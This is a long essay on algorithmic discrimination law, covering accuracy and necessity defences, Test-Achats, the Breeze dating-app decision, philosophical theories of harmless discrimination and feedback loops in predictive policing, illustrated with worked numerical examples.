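Gerards and Xenidis (2021) warn in *Algorithmic discrimination in Europe* that, under the EU's approach, courts may class a model's discrimination as indirect by default if nobody can trace whether the model relied on a protected ground. The company can then use the open-ended justification test instead of the narrow exceptions for direct discrimination, so an opaque system gives it a better defence.

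### Whether accuracy is enough

A company that has to justify a model will usually begin by pointing to its accuracy. Hacker (2018), in *Teaching Fairness to Artificial Intelligence*, warned that the statistical basis of machine learning generally gives companies a "fast-track to justification". According to Kelly-Lyth, his reasoning is that the prediction itself provides a legitimate aim, such as identifying good employees, and an accurate model is suitable for that aim. The model will probably also outperform human judgment, so the company can claim that no similarly effective alternative exists. In Hacker's view, the company need not explain why particular factors matter. He presents this as a problem with the law.

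Kelly-Lyth replies that an accurate model may only be good at predicting the outcomes of an unequal world. Suppose a company employs 100 men and 100 women, and half of each group are good at their jobs. The managers give good ratings to all 50 good men but only 30 of the 50 good women, and to no one else. If the company measures accuracy against these ratings, a model that reproduces them perfectly scores 100%, although it overlooks 20 good women. A model that correctly identified every good employee would score only 90%, because it would disagree with the managers about those 20 women. A company that chose the model with the higher score would therefore choose the one that overlooks them.

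In *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell argue that EU non-discrimination law aims to reduce inequality over time as well as to prevent new discrimination. They therefore criticise fairness measures that a model can satisfy by reproducing existing inequality exactly, because such measures treat the present state of society as neutral.

This objection is harder to use in court than Kelly-Lyth's. In the company with biased managers, the model's predictions about 20 women are wrong. But in the earlier welfare agency example, a model may correctly predict more overpayments in group A, perhaps because more of its members work irregular hours. The inequality behind that difference may be unjust, yet the agency still has a good reason to look for real overpayments. It makes more sense to consider the injustice when weighing the burden on group A against the agency's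 aim than to deny that the model is accurate.

Kelly-Lyth suggests two ways courts could limit the accuracy defence. If an employer uses software to predict "culture fit", a court could hold that preserving the existing culture is not a legitimate aim. A court could also require employers to explain why the features their model scores highly are relevant to the job. Kelly-Lyth concedes that case law may not require such an explanation, but nothing in the legislation prevents courts from requiring one. She quotes the American scholar Michael Selmi, who doubts that a US court would accept an unexplained correlation, especially from a model built on biased data.

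Correcting a biased model can make it more or less accurate, depending on the source of the bias. In a summary published by AI Laws, Hacker explains that removing biased training data generally improves predictions, while removing discrimination by proxy makes them worse. For example, employees who live far from work may perform less well, and many of them may belong to an ethnic minority. An employer who ignored distance would treat them better but lose information that helps predict performance. An employer who uses distance therefore has a much stronger accuracy defence than the company with biased managers, although Hacker admits that the two kinds of bias are often difficult to tell apart, particularly for victims.

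### Test-Achats and true generalisations

Sometimes nobody disputes the statistics behind a difference in treatment. On average, women live longer than men, and men cause more serious traffic accidents. An EU directive of 2004 required insurers to charge both sexes the same, but let member states exempt insurers where accurate data showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. Belgium used the exemption for life insurance. The consumer organisation Test-Achats and two individuals challenged the Belgian law, and in March 2011 the Court of Justice of the European Union declared the exemption invalid from 21 December 2012.

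The judges' reasoning was narrower than this result suggests, and they did not hold that a statistical difference can never justify treating the sexes differently. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, had argued that men and women might not be in comparable situations if their risks differed. The judges answered that the directive itself assumed they were comparable, since its purpose was to introduce equal premiums. An exemption without a time limit could defeat that purpose.

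Advocate General Kokott (2010), in *Association Belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others*, had advised the court to go further. She accepted that insurers have to judge people partly by groups, because they can hardly predict what will happen to an individual. But she thought that, because people have no influence over their sex or skin colour, insurers should not use either, even though an insurer might link skin colour to the risk of skin cancer.

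In Kokott's view, apart from measures to help a disadvantaged group, direct sex discrimination is permissible only if it is certain that relevant differences between men and women make it necessary. Differences in average life expectancy do not provide that certainty, because life expectancy also depends on work, diet, exercise and social conditions. Insurers who rely on these averages use sex as a substitute for facts that are harder to record. Kokott did not accept that convenience or the prospect of higher premiums for some customers justified this.

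The cost to those customers is still the best argument against her position. Suppose 6% of male drivers and 3% of female drivers cause an accident each year, at an average cost of €5,000. Ignoring overheads, an insurer that priced by sex would charge men €300 and women €150. With equal numbers of male and female customers, a common premium would be €225. Pricing by sex makes the 94% of men who cause no accident pay for the 6% who do. A common premium makes careful women pay for those men too, so it also generalises, but about a larger group.

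Kokott's argument is therefore most convincing where the insurer could directly record what matters, such as distance driven or past accidents. Where it cannot, the ban only changes who bears the cost of the missing information. Her comparison with skin colour relies on a moral argument against generalising from such attributes, not on the availability of better data.

In *Carvalho Pinto de Sousa Morais v. Portugal* (2017), the Strasbourg Court objected to an unchecked generalisation. Medical negligence had left a woman unable to have sexual relations, and a Portuguese court reduced her damages because she was 50 with two children, assuming that sex mattered less at that age. In two earlier cases about men in their fifties, the Portuguese courts had not treated age as relevant. The Strasbourg Court found a breach of Article 14 and criticised the Portuguese court for not considering whether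 the assumption was true of her.

A lender can still mark down people who have missed payments, even though many of them will repay the next loan. But when the law strictly protects the attribute that defines a group, a correct average for that group, such as women or an ethnic minority, is not enough to justify a difference in treatment. The decision-maker should look for the facts behind the average.

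### A second model that is almost as good

Disputes about algorithms will often depend on necessity, because developers can usually build another model. The agency with 10,000 recipients has a model that flags 1,000 people and finds 360 of 600 overpayments. Suppose a developer offers it a second model with the following results:

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged in group A (of 2,000) | 400 (20%) | 290 (14.5%) |
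| Flagged in group B (of 8,000) | 600 (7.5%) | 710 (8.9%) |
| Overpayments found (of 600) | 360 | 350 |
| Correctly paid people flagged | 640 | 650 |

The agency can argue that it may keep the first model. Kelly-Lyth describes a duty to adopt a less biased system if it is equally accurate and reasonably available, and the second model is less accurate because it finds ten fewer overpayments and wrongly flags ten more people. It also flags 110 more people in group B, who might wonder why the burden should fall on them. If the agency has to miss ten more overpayments to reduce the disparity, a court may next expect it to miss 50. The Strasbourg Court's deference on welfare policy would also help the agency.

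The claimants can answer that the difference in performance is too small to matter. The second model finds less than 3% fewer overpayments than the first, and that difference may be due to chance. With 600 overpayments, each model's detection rate has a margin of error of about four percentage points, while the two rates differ by less than two points. Hacker's version of the test refers to "similarly effective" alternatives, which allows a slight loss of effectiveness.

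The agency could also make up the loss by flagging more people. If one in five extra flags were correct, it would need 50 more investigations to find ten more overpayments. Even if all 50 were of people in group A, that group would face 340 investigations instead of 400. The agency would have to pay for the extra work, but under EU law cost alone cannot justify a difference in treatment.

The balance also favours the claimants. If the second model finds ten fewer overpayments in group A and the same number in group B, it wrongly flags 180 people in group A instead of 280. Group A's false positive rate falls from 15.6% to 10%, while group B's rises from 4.7% to 6.2%.

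The claimants have the better case, at least once the agency knows about the second model and can afford it. The answer would probably be different if the second model found only 250 overpayments, because the agency would then find almost a third fewer than it does now. But an agency cannot just wait for someone to offer it a better model. Kelly-Lyth thinks the duty to use the least biased option arguably includes making reasonable efforts to remove bias from an existing system. She also points out that a practice that is justified at first can later stop being justified.

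### Less biased than the people it replaces

Some organisations concede that their system is biased but say that their staff were more biased. Kelly-Lyth imagines two employers whose managers tend to underrate women. Employer A introduces a scoring tool that also gives women lower scores on average, but is less biased than the managers. Employer B has read about algorithmic bias, so it keeps the managers' reviews.

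Employer A can argue that it chose the least biased method available. Hacker would accept this defence if the tool significantly and verifiably reduces bias compared with other methods. Kelly-Lyth expects courts to agree if they first accept that the tool is suitable.

If the tool works as well as the managers and is easy to obtain, a woman at employer B can argue that the managers' reviews are no longer necessary and that her employer has to automate them. Kelly-Lyth finds it jarring that equality law might require a biased system. She thinks a court would be unlikely to insist on a particular tool, because both employers have other options, such as training their managers or giving the reviews less weight.

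Her answer also weakens employer A's defence. Suppose the managers promote 20% of men and 10% of equally good women, while the tool promotes 20% of men and 14% of women. The tool is an improvement, but if the employer could raise the women's figure to 18% by retraining the tool on corrected records, the managers' bias does not justify leaving it at 14%. Zuiderveen Borgesius notes that it matters whether we compare an algorithm with real people, who sometimes discriminate, or with an ideal world without discrimination. The necessity test falls between the two, since it compares the tool with the best option the employer could reasonably have used.

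An employer also needs evidence for this defence, so it has to measure its managers' bias before it replaces them. A lower average bias may not be enough either. Gerards and Xenidis warn that algorithms can spread discrimination faster and more widely than people do. If 50 managers have different prejudices, a woman overlooked by one may do better in another department, but a single tool will treat her the same way everywhere. If the tool discriminates directly, the employer generally cannot justify this, however prejudiced the managers were.

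### Sex in medical dosing

Suppose a hospital's software recommends a lower dose of a drug for women because their bodies break it down more slowly. Under the preamble to the directive at issue in *Test-Achats*, men and women are not in comparable situations where differences in healthcare result from physical differences between them. The lower dose is therefore not discrimination, and the hospital does not need an exception.

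Ignoring sex could itself be a breach. The Strasbourg Court also counts it as discrimination when a state, without justification, treats people the same although their situations are relevantly different. In *Çam v. Turkey* (2016), it ruled against Turkey because a music academy had refused to enrol a blind student, and it held that discrimination can include a refusal to adapt teaching methods. If a public hospital gave everyone a dose that suited only men, women could make a similar argument. Following the Dutch advice to leave out protected attributes would be harmful in that case.

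The exemption covers only differences that have a physical cause. If the software recommended less pain relief for women because doctors used to take their pain less seriously, it would be repeating a prejudice. And if the right dose depends entirely on weight and kidney function, the hospital should use those measurements rather than sex, which would then be the kind of substitute that Kokott rejected.

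### Breeze and the correction of bias

A company that discovers a disparity may worry that correcting it would also be discrimination. The Dutch dating app Breeze took this question to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which later ruled on Facebook's job advertisements. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2025) analyse the Breeze decision in *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case*.

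Breeze shows its users only a few profiles a day, so its matching algorithm strongly influences whom they meet. The algorithm uses profile texts and records of who liked whom, but has no access to photographs or data on ethnicity. Some users complained that they saw little ethnic diversity, and Breeze came to suspect that the algorithm showed dark-skinned users less often. Most users have light skin, and Breeze assumed that people often prefer a partner of their own ethnicity. If so, dark-skinned users would match less often, and the algorithm would show them less often because it favoured profiles with a higher chance of a match.

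An algorithm can turn a small difference in popularity into a large difference in exposure. Suppose the average user likes 10% of light-skinned profiles and 8% of dark-skinned ones. If the app shows each user only a few profiles a day and picks those most likely to succeed, it may show hardly any dark-skinned people, although they are almost as popular. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius call this popularity bias and think it plausible that Breeze's algorithm had it.

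In September 2023 the Institute found that Breeze's algorithm discriminated indirectly. Users are free to prefer certain ethnicities when they choose a date, but a company offering a service is not. Because Breeze had not tried to justify the disparity, the Institute told the company that it was required, not just allowed, to prevent it.

The decision is weak evidence that such algorithms are unlawful. It is advisory, it relied on Breeze's own assumptions without a statistical test, and it did not decide whether Breeze could have justified the disparity. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius think a justification was possible. Matching people is a plausible aim, and the algorithm would be suitable if it produced more matches than random suggestions. Necessity would be difficult to show, because dating companies reveal little about their algorithms and there is hardly any research on alternatives.

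The decision is more useful on correcting bias. Dutch law allows positive discrimination, which gives a disadvantaged group a privileged position, only if it is proportionate. In 2019 Eindhoven University of Technology reserved all its academic vacancies for women for a limited time, and the Institute rejected the plan. The Institute later approved a version restricted to disciplines in which fewer than 35% of the academics were women. Breeze did not have to meet these conditions, because the Institute reasoned that removing a disadvantage gives dark-skinned users a more equal position, not a privileged one.

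Hilde Weerts and other scholars, whose work De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius discuss, expect that courts applying current EU case law would probably treat corrections to an algorithm as quotas, which are lawful only under strict conditions. They argue that courts should not treat a correction this way if it removes bias already in the system.

The distinction between removing a disadvantage and giving a privilege is sensible, but it depends on how one measures equality. If dark-skinned people make up 10% of Breeze's users and receive 4% of the daily places, raising their share to 10% seems to remove a disadvantage, and raising it to 20% would give them a privilege. A critic could object that even 10% is too much if dark-skinned users' profiles receive fewer likes. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius note that the law has no rules on how to measure discrimination in digital systems.

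The method of correction matters too. Breeze could reduce the weight of popularity for everyone, and would need information about ethnicity only to check the result. Or it could add points to the profiles of dark-skinned users, which would treat individuals differently because of their ethnicity. The welfare agency has a similar choice between adopting the second model and setting a separate threshold for each group.

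Separate thresholds for different ethnic groups are difficult to reconcile with the Strasbourg Court's near-absolute rule against differences in treatment based on ethnic origin. But the Court also accepts some unequal rules that correct existing inequalities. In *Horváth and Kiss v. Hungary* (2013), it required positive measures for Roma pupils, whose group had suffered discrimination in education with lasting effects. Its rule on ethnic origin therefore cannot exclude every use of ethnicity to correct inequality. An agency that can reduce the disparity by changing the model for everyone has little reason to use separate thresholds, whose legality is uncertain.

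## Whether unequal treatment is a wrong when nothing else is lost

According to premise 4, using a discriminatory system breaches the right even if the person loses nothing else. Most people in the cases so far also lost something else, such as a loan or a place in an ordinary school, so it is hard to tell from those cases whether the unequal treatment was a wrong in itself.

Suppose an engineering company has ten vacancies and forty applicants. Its model scores each applicant out of 100 and deducts five points from women. One engineer scores 86 instead of 91 and drops from second place to fourth. The company hires the top ten, so she still gets the job, with the same pay and duties as if she had placed second. She never hears about the deduction, and it doesn't change any other applicant's result.

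Most people would say the company should not have used this model. It is less obvious that the company wronged the engineer or breached her right to non-discrimination. Philosophers disagree about what makes discrimination wrong, and their theories imply different conclusions about her case.

### Harm

The theory least favourable to premise 4 comes from the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen. *Harmless Discrimination* (Slavny and Parr, 2015) quotes his view that discrimination is wrong, when it is, "because it makes people worse off" than they would have been without it. The engineer is no worse off, so on this view the company has not wronged her. The theory is attractive because people who complain of discrimination usually complain about what they lost because of it.

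Lippert-Rasmussen himself discusses a case that is difficult for the harm theory. In 1930s Germany, the head of a university denies a lecturer a promotion because he is Jewish. This forces the lecturer to emigrate to the United States, where he ends up much better off. Surely the head still acted wrongly. A defender of the harm theory can reply that the lecturer ended up better off only by coincidence, or that the decision contributed to a persecution that harmed Jews in general. The lecturer also lost a promotion he wanted, even if later events made up for it.

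These replies give a harm theorist good reasons to condemn the engineering company's model. If the company uses it for every vacancy, it will eventually reject a woman because of those five points. But that would be that applicant's complaint. The engineer herself could complain only that the company exposed her to a risk, and that risk did not materialize.

Slavny and Parr designed several cases to which the replies do not apply. In one, a member of a firm's staff votes against appointing an applicant because of her skin colour, knowing that his colleagues have already agreed to appoint her. His vote does no harm and creates no risk, yet it seems wrong. In another, a teacher gives pupils unjustified detentions but spares those from ethnic minorities because she prefers to avoid their company. These pupils are better off than their classmates. Slavny and Parr conclude that discrimination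 can be wrong without causing harm, although harm makes it worse.

A harm theorist could insist that the voter only showed a bad character and did nothing impermissible. Slavny and Parr answer that motives affect permissibility in other cases too. If criminals threaten to kill a woman's family unless she robs a post office, they argue, she still acts impermissibly if she robs it just for the thrill. This example is less convincing than the vote, because the robbery has a benefit that the vote lacks. It saves her family whatever her motive, and many people would say that she did the right thing for a bad reason.

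Another way to save the harm theory is to count an affront to someone's dignity as a harm. Slavny and Parr object that the theory would then hardly differ from its rivals. Whether the affront counts as a harm matters little for premise 4, because someone can be wronged in this way and still get the job.

### Disrespect and demeaning treatment

Slavny and Parr think that the discriminator's reasons are part of what makes discrimination wrong. The American legal scholar Benjamin Eidelson (2015) similarly argues that some discrimination is intrinsically wrong because it disrespects the personhood of the people it disfavours. An employer can disrespect a woman and still hire her, so this theory can support finding a breach even when nothing else is lost.

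Respecting people includes treating them as individuals. In several opinions, US Supreme Court justices have written that the government owes this to every citizen and must not see anyone as merely a member of a group defined by race, religion, sex or nationality. If every classification by race or sex violates this principle, each one is a personal wrong even when nobody loses anything else, and Premise 4 would be easy to defend.

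Eidelson rejects that reading in *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness*. He thinks that treating someone as an individual means taking due account of what her own choices show about her, and that it never requires ignoring true and relevant facts, including her race. He had already argued in *Treating People as Individuals* (2013) that the principle does not rule out generalisations. In a biased society, respect may even require attention to race or sex. For example, if clients prefer male engineers, a woman who has won as many contracts as a man has probably shown more skill.

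Eidelson's objection clearly applies to the Finnish credit company, because its score reflected almost nothing about how the applicant had run his own life. The engineering company's model used the engineer's whole record before deducting five points. If the deduction reflected a real difference that her record did not show, the model might pass Eidelson's test of individuality. More likely, the deduction comes from managers who used to underrate women, in which case it distorts the evidence of what she has achieved.

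Eidelson's broader idea of respect also includes giving everyone's interests equal weight. An employer that knew the deduction was baseless and kept it would fail to do that. An employer that believed it was justified is a harder case, because a mistake about the evidence need not show disrespect.

Deborah Hellman, another American legal scholar, argues in *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* that distinguishing between people is wrong when it demeans any of them. Her theory is not based on the discriminator's attitude. To demean someone, an act must express that she is less worthy of respect than others, and whoever acts must have the power to put her down. An employee who spits at her boss expresses contempt, but in Hellman's view she normally lacks the power to lower the boss's status. An employer usually has that power over applicants.

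A rule's meaning depends on its social context. Engineering firms excluded women for a long time, so taking five points off women's applications means something different from taking five points off late ones. On Hellman's theory, the company may well have demeaned the engineer even though it hired her. The fact that she didn't know about the deduction probably doesn't excuse the company, since the rule's meaning doesn't depend on how she feels about it.

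The secrecy is still awkward for this theory, because people don't see a number inside a model the way passers-by see a sign reading "men only". A defender can reply that the deduction would mean the same to anyone who discovered it. That seems right, though the wrong then depends on what people would understand rather than on what anyone has understood.

Hellman's theory also covers fewer cases than the law does. It is hard to see how the Finnish credit score demeaned a man who spoke the majority language, but the tribunal still found direct discrimination.

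### The position of groups

The Canadian legal philosopher Sophia Moreau thinks Hellman pays too little attention to the power of social groups. In *Faces of Inequality*, she points out that a white employee who spits at a Black boss in front of white colleagues can indeed lower the boss's social status. She also thinks subordination involves more than a message. Some restaurants require waitresses to wear tight clothes and high heels while waiters dress comfortably. These dress codes convey a message about women, but they also make it harder for waitresses to move and deny them a choice that men have.

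Moreau describes three ways of failing to treat people as equals, each of which is enough to wrong them. The first is to subordinate them. The second is to deny them deliberative freedom where they have a right to it. By this she means the freedom to live by their own values without constantly having to allow for other people's assumptions about their sex, race or similar traits. The third is to leave them without a basic good, such as clean water, that they need to take part in society as equals.

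The engineer has the job, so she does not lack a basic good. If women knew about the deduction, they might feel they needed a better record than a man before applying, which would limit their deliberative freedom. The engineer doesn't know about it, so her best complaint under Moreau's theory is subordination.

That complaint may not belong to her personally. Moreau distinguishes personal wrongs, which give an individual a claim to redress, from group wrongs, which should be remedied by changing a practice. Toronto's transit authority displayed artists' sketches of passengers in which almost all the recognisable people were white men, although most passengers belonged to visible minorities. No individual passenger was entitled to a portrait, but Moreau thinks the programme wronged these groups by treating them as invisible. Similarly, if a deduction helps keep women's standing in engineering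 low, the company has a reason to remove it, but this doesn't give each woman a claim of her own.

However, Moreau accepts that marking someone out as inferior can be a personal wrong. The Toronto artists overlooked a crowd, whereas the model lowered this particular woman's score by five points. She therefore has a plausible personal claim, though perhaps only to an acknowledgement and a corrected score.

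In *Discrimination, Pluralism, and Social Subordination*, Sangiovanni objects that Moreau never explains when and why subordination is wrong. This gap matters for premise 4. If subordination is wrong only because it eventually makes people's lives worse, Moreau's theory gives the engineer little more than Lippert-Rasmussen's does.

Moreau also separates wronging a person from acting wrongly all things considered. A company might wrong the engineer and still have a sufficient reason for what it did. Similarly, a Canadian court can find a violation of the constitutional right to equality and then hold that it was justified. Under the treaties discussed earlier, a justified difference in treatment is not discrimination, so a wrong in Moreau's sense does not always breach them.

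In *A Theory of Discrimination Law*, the legal theorist Tarunabh Khaitan argues that discrimination law exists to reduce substantial and lasting disadvantages between groups. Hiring the engineer did not make women worse off relative to men. But a law with this purpose has good reason to forbid all such deductions, since courts could hardly measure how each one affects the position of women. Khaitan's theory can therefore support the engineer's claim of a legal breach even if she lost nothing else, but the claim would rest on the position of women generally rather than on anything she has suffered.

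### Software without attitudes

Suppose nobody at the company chose the deduction. The model learned it from old performance ratings, and the managers do not know about it. Software has no attitudes, so it cannot disrespect anyone. The law on direct discrimination does not require a bad motive, but this is a serious objection to the moral theories. Slavny and Parr explain why the racist voter acts wrongly by looking at his reasons, and a model has none.

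Thomsen, in *Three lessons for and from algorithmic discrimination*, separates what a model does from what its owner intends. He compares four hiring models that disadvantage women. Two belong to employers who want to avoid hiring women, and two to employers with no such aim. In each pair, one model uses sex as an input and the other uses features that predict performance only because they correlate with sex. Thomsen argues that the inputs alone determine whether the model discriminates directly or indirectly, and that an employer who picks a model to exclude women commits a separate act of discrimination by picking it.

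Thomsen imagines an employer who prefers applicants from certain schools and with certain hobbies because he expects this to keep women out, but whose ideas about women are so outdated that the policy does not disadvantage them. The employer has discriminated in choosing the policy, even though the policy itself does not discriminate. Thomsen doubts that bad attitudes make an act of discrimination worse, and thinks they mainly affect how we should judge the person.

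One reply to the objection is that meaning is social. A dress code has no attitudes either, but it can still demean waitresses. In Moreau's example, a step keeps a man in a wheelchair out of a shop and reinforces the assumption that a normal customer can walk, whatever the builder was thinking. On her theory and Hellman's, a learned deduction can wrong the engineer in the same way as one a manager wrote down.

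Another reply is that people remain answerable for the rule. Someone chose to train the model on the ratings, and someone decided to use it for hiring. Moreau, in *Indirect Discrimination*, distinguishes blame from a weaker kind of responsibility, under which it is fair to make people bear the cost of changing a policy and compensating those it disadvantaged. She also thinks that many discriminators are negligent. A company that never tests whether its model marks down women is careless about their interests, which can be a form of disrespect even if the company does not think less of them.

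This is a good answer to a company that could easily have found the deduction. A company that had tested the model properly and still missed the problem would have to correct the model once it knew, but it would be a stretch to say that it had disrespected the engineer. A theory based on attitudes therefore supports premise 4 for only some automated decisions, a limit that Hellman's and Moreau's theories do not have.

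### Discrimination between groups

Thomsen also argues that, even if software can discriminate, many algorithms only discriminate *between* people, not *against* them, because a prediction is neither an advantage nor a disadvantage until someone acts on it. A gym discriminates against women if it gives them worse changing rooms than men, but it only discriminates between women and men if it provides separate rooms of equal quality.

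Thomsen's main example is a model that uses sex and ethnicity to diagnose a dangerous disease more accurately. Doctors treat the patients it identifies, and every group benefits. Thomsen then imagines a racist and sexist dystopia in which the authorities kill women and members of ethnic minorities whom the same model diagnoses as ill. This is horrific discrimination, but the model and its predictions have not changed. A court can likewise use a score for the risk of reoffending to keep someone in prison longer or to offer extra help. Thomsen concludes that it may be more useful to look for discrimination in how people use a model's output than in the model itself.

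On this view, the engineer's score of 86 was not yet a disadvantage. It would have become one if the company had rejected her because of it, but the company hired her. Thomsen's argument does not weaken premise 2, which already refers to a system in use. It is a bigger problem for premise 4, because if she loses nothing when the company uses her score, she may have no grounds for complaint.

The argument is weaker for hiring than for medicine. The diagnostic model uses sex because this makes its predictions more accurate, whereas the hiring model may be repeating managers' prejudice and giving false information about the engineer. The company also built its ranking to distribute jobs, so its use was fixed in advance. Being further back in a queue is a disadvantage even if everyone in it gets served, but it is a slight one, and a court might not think it enough.

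### How much disadvantage courts require

Few judgments concern people who lost nothing else through unequal treatment, because such people seldom find out about it and have little reason to sue. The Strasbourg Court's decision on the Hungarian pupils' exam timetable suggests that a trivial inconvenience is not enough to establish a breach.

The US Supreme Court also requires some harm in employment cases. In *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024), a police sergeant said her department had transferred her because she was a woman. She kept her rank and pay but lost, among other things, a regular weekday schedule. The Court held that an employee must show some harm from such a transfer, though it need not be significant. The engineer would struggle to show even that much harm.

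An older American case, *Heckler v. Mathews* (1984), helps her more. Mathews, a retired man, challenged a rule that gave him a lower social security benefit than a woman in his position would have received. He could not gain financially by winning, because Congress had provided that if a court struck down the rule, women would lose the extra money and men would get nothing more. The Supreme Court still allowed him to sue, because discrimination can cause serious injury by marking people as inferior, but it then upheld the rule. The case supports the idea that unequal treatment is an injury in itself, although Mathews, unlike the engineer, did receive a smaller benefit.

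In Europe, the most important case is *Feryn* (2008). A director of Feryn, a Belgian company that sold and installed doors, said publicly that it would not employ "immigrants" because customers did not want them in their homes. The Belgian equality body took the company to court without naming anyone it had rejected. According to Personnel Today (2008), the first court dismissed the claim because the statements were only evidence of potential discrimination. At the EU's Court of Justice, the British and Irish governments argued that an employer that had not acted on its words could not have discriminated directly.

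The Court of Justice disagreed. Its ruling, reproduced in Law and Pluralism's *Centrum voor gelijkheid van kansen en voor racismebestrijding v. Firma Feryn NV*, treats such a public declaration as direct discrimination, even without an identifiable victim, because it is "clearly likely to strongly dissuade certain candidates" from applying. New Law Journal explains that the employer could still defend itself by showing that its actual recruitment did not match the statements, and that national law had to provide effective sanctions even if no victim could be found.

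*Collective discrimination without an identifiable victim in EU law* (Ceccaroni, 2020) describes *Feryn* as the first case in which the court explicitly gave direct protection to a group. The court confirmed this approach in *NH* (2020), which concerned an Italian lawyer who said on the radio that he would never want to employ gay people in his firm. He was not recruiting at the time, but the court held that EU law could still apply if the link between his remarks and the firm's hiring was not merely hypothetical.

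*Feryn* gives less support than is sometimes thought to the idea that discrimination needs no loss. The court did not require a named victim, but its reason was that the statement would discourage real people from applying and so make it harder for them to find work. A company's announcement that its software marked down women would have the same effect, but the engineering company's deduction is secret and discourages nobody. The engineer's case is stronger than *Feryn* in one respect, because the company applied the rule to her. She could argue that a lower score is less favourable treatment in itself, but neither judgment settles whether that is enough, so her legal claim is weaker than her moral one.

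### Making everyone worse off

An employer can also end unequal treatment without improving anyone's position, which philosophers call levelling down. Derek Parfit used this possibility to argue against valuing equality for its own sake. If equality is good in itself, then taking a benefit away from those who have it is good in one way even if nobody else gains, which many people find absurd.

In the engineer's case, levelling down is harmless. If the company deducts five points from men as well, she returns to second place, and men lose only an unfair lead. In most other cases, levelling down does harm. The welfare agency in the earlier example could raise group B's false positive rate to group A's by wrongly flagging about 820 more people, but group A would face just as many investigations as before.

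The law sometimes accepts equality achieved by taking a benefit away from everyone. In Austria, Good Friday was once a paid holiday only for members of certain churches. In *Cresco Investigation* (2019), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this directly discriminated against a man who belonged to none of them. Until Austria changed the law, private employers had to give other employees the same advantage. Austria then abolished the holiday for everyone, though employees could choose a day of their existing leave as a personal holiday.

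After the reform, an employee outside those churches still had no extra paid day off, but he no longer had a complaint about religious discrimination. His complaint must therefore have been about how the law treated him compared with others, and not just about the missing holiday. This is some of the best evidence for the claim that unequal treatment by an algorithm is itself a wrong. It also shows that people may gain little from the right to non-discrimination if nothing else guarantees them the benefit.

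Equal treatment can be demeaning. In the 1960s, the city of Jackson, Mississippi, closed its public swimming pools after courts ordered it to desegregate its facilities. In *Palmer v. Thompson* (1971), the US Supreme Court found no violation of equal protection, since the pools were closed to everyone. But Black residents could reasonably conclude that the city would rather have no pools than let them swim with white people. On Hellman's theory, the closure could demean them even though it treated everyone the same.

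Moreau thinks Parfit is right about inequality in general but that his objection misses what discrimination law means by equality. In her view, the law requires treating people as deserving the same respect as others, and also as deserving respect in absolute terms. An agency that wrongly investigated everyone at the higher rate would meet only the first requirement. If the right is meant to protect people's standing as equals, the agency should remove the excess investigations in group A. Spreading them to group B is a poor substitute, even where a court would allow it.

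## How the harm grows when another right is withheld

The engineer in the hiring example lost five points and nothing else. Most people who complain about an algorithm have lost more than that, such as their liberty, medical care or income, and premise 5 holds that this adds a further breach and a greater harm. Writers often call this compounding, but they use the word for at least four different things:

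| What happens | Example | What it adds in law |
|---|---|---|
| One decision breaches two rights | Police arrest an innocent Black man after a face-recognition error that is more common for Black people | A second breach, if the arrest is also arbitrary |
| Several organisations use one biased score | A low credit score costs a woman a loan, then a flat, then a job | A possible breach each time someone relies on the score |
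| Biased results become training data | Extra patrols lead to extra arrests, which attract more patrols | No separate breach, but more people suffer the original one |
| A decision builds on an earlier injustice | An employer rejects an applicant for lacking skills that her underfunded school never taught | No breach by itself, though it may support a claim of indirect discrimination |

The wrongly arrested man can rely on both Article 26 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and Article 9, which forbids arbitrary arrest. He could make the Article 9 complaint even if the software were equally accurate for everyone. Counting breaches is harder under an accessory guarantee such as Article 14 of the European Convention, because a court can find discrimination within the ambit of another right that the state has not breached. Someone can therefore lose something valuable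 and have only one breach to complain of, the discrimination itself.

### One score, several refusals

Credit scores are the usual example of a number that is reused in different decisions about the same person. Ashwini K.P. (2024), who succeeded Achiume as UN special rapporteur on racism, notes in her report *Contemporary forms of racism, racial discrimination, xenophobia and related intolerance* that these scores can correlate strongly with race. A designer who uses them to measure risk may disadvantage some groups without intending to.

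Suppose a score wrongly marks 20% of reliable people in group A as risky, and a lender, a landlord and an employer each turn away everyone with a bad mark. If all three use the same score, 20% of reliable people in group A are refused the loan, the flat and the job. If each used a separate score with the same error rate and unrelated mistakes, 49% would be refused at least one of the three, but only 0.8% would be refused all of them. The total number of refusals is the same, but sharing the score concentrates them on fewer people, who are each refused all three.

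In law, each organisation that uses a score makes its own decision and needs its own justification for any disparity. Justifying a disparity becomes harder the further the use is from the score's original purpose. Missed payments may be a good reason to refuse someone a loan, but they are a much weaker reason to refuse them a job.

Britain's A-level grades have similarly wide effects because both universities and employers rely on them. When the exams were cancelled in 2020 because of the pandemic, the regulator adjusted teachers' predicted grades with an algorithm that used each school's past results. According to Ashwini K.P., the algorithm lowered the grades of 40% of students, many of them at schools in poorer areas, and raised those of a disproportionate number at fee-paying schools. The government reversed the adjustments, but the episode still disrupted university admissions.

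### How records drift apart

Uneven inspections can bias a model's training data, as the earlier example of benefit fraud in two districts showed. The effect over several rounds depends on how the authority uses its records.

Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but the police have recorded 60 offences in the first and 40 in the second because they patrolled the first more heavily. The force has ten patrols, and each records 20 offences a year in either district. The table shows the total records for the two districts under two rules, with the first district's share in brackets.

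| Rule for placing patrols | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to past records | 60 and 40 (60%) | 180 and 120 (60%) | 300 and 200 (60%) | 420 and 280 (60%) |
| Eight of ten go where records are higher | 60 and 40 (60%) | 220 and 80 (73%) | 380 and 120 (76%) | 540 and 160 (77%) |

Under the proportional rule, the first district's share never changes, so the police never find out that the districts are equal. The difference between the totals still grows from 20 to 140. Under the other rule, its share rises towards 80%, which is just the share of patrols that the police send there.

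These results assume that offences enter the records only if a patrol finds them, that old records never expire, and that patrols neither deter crime nor run out of offences to find. If residents reported crime equally often in both districts, their reports would pull the shares back towards 50%, but they may not. In a simulation for Bogotá by Nil-Jana Akpinar and colleagues, a model trained on victims' reports predicted too few hotspots in districts where people report less crime.

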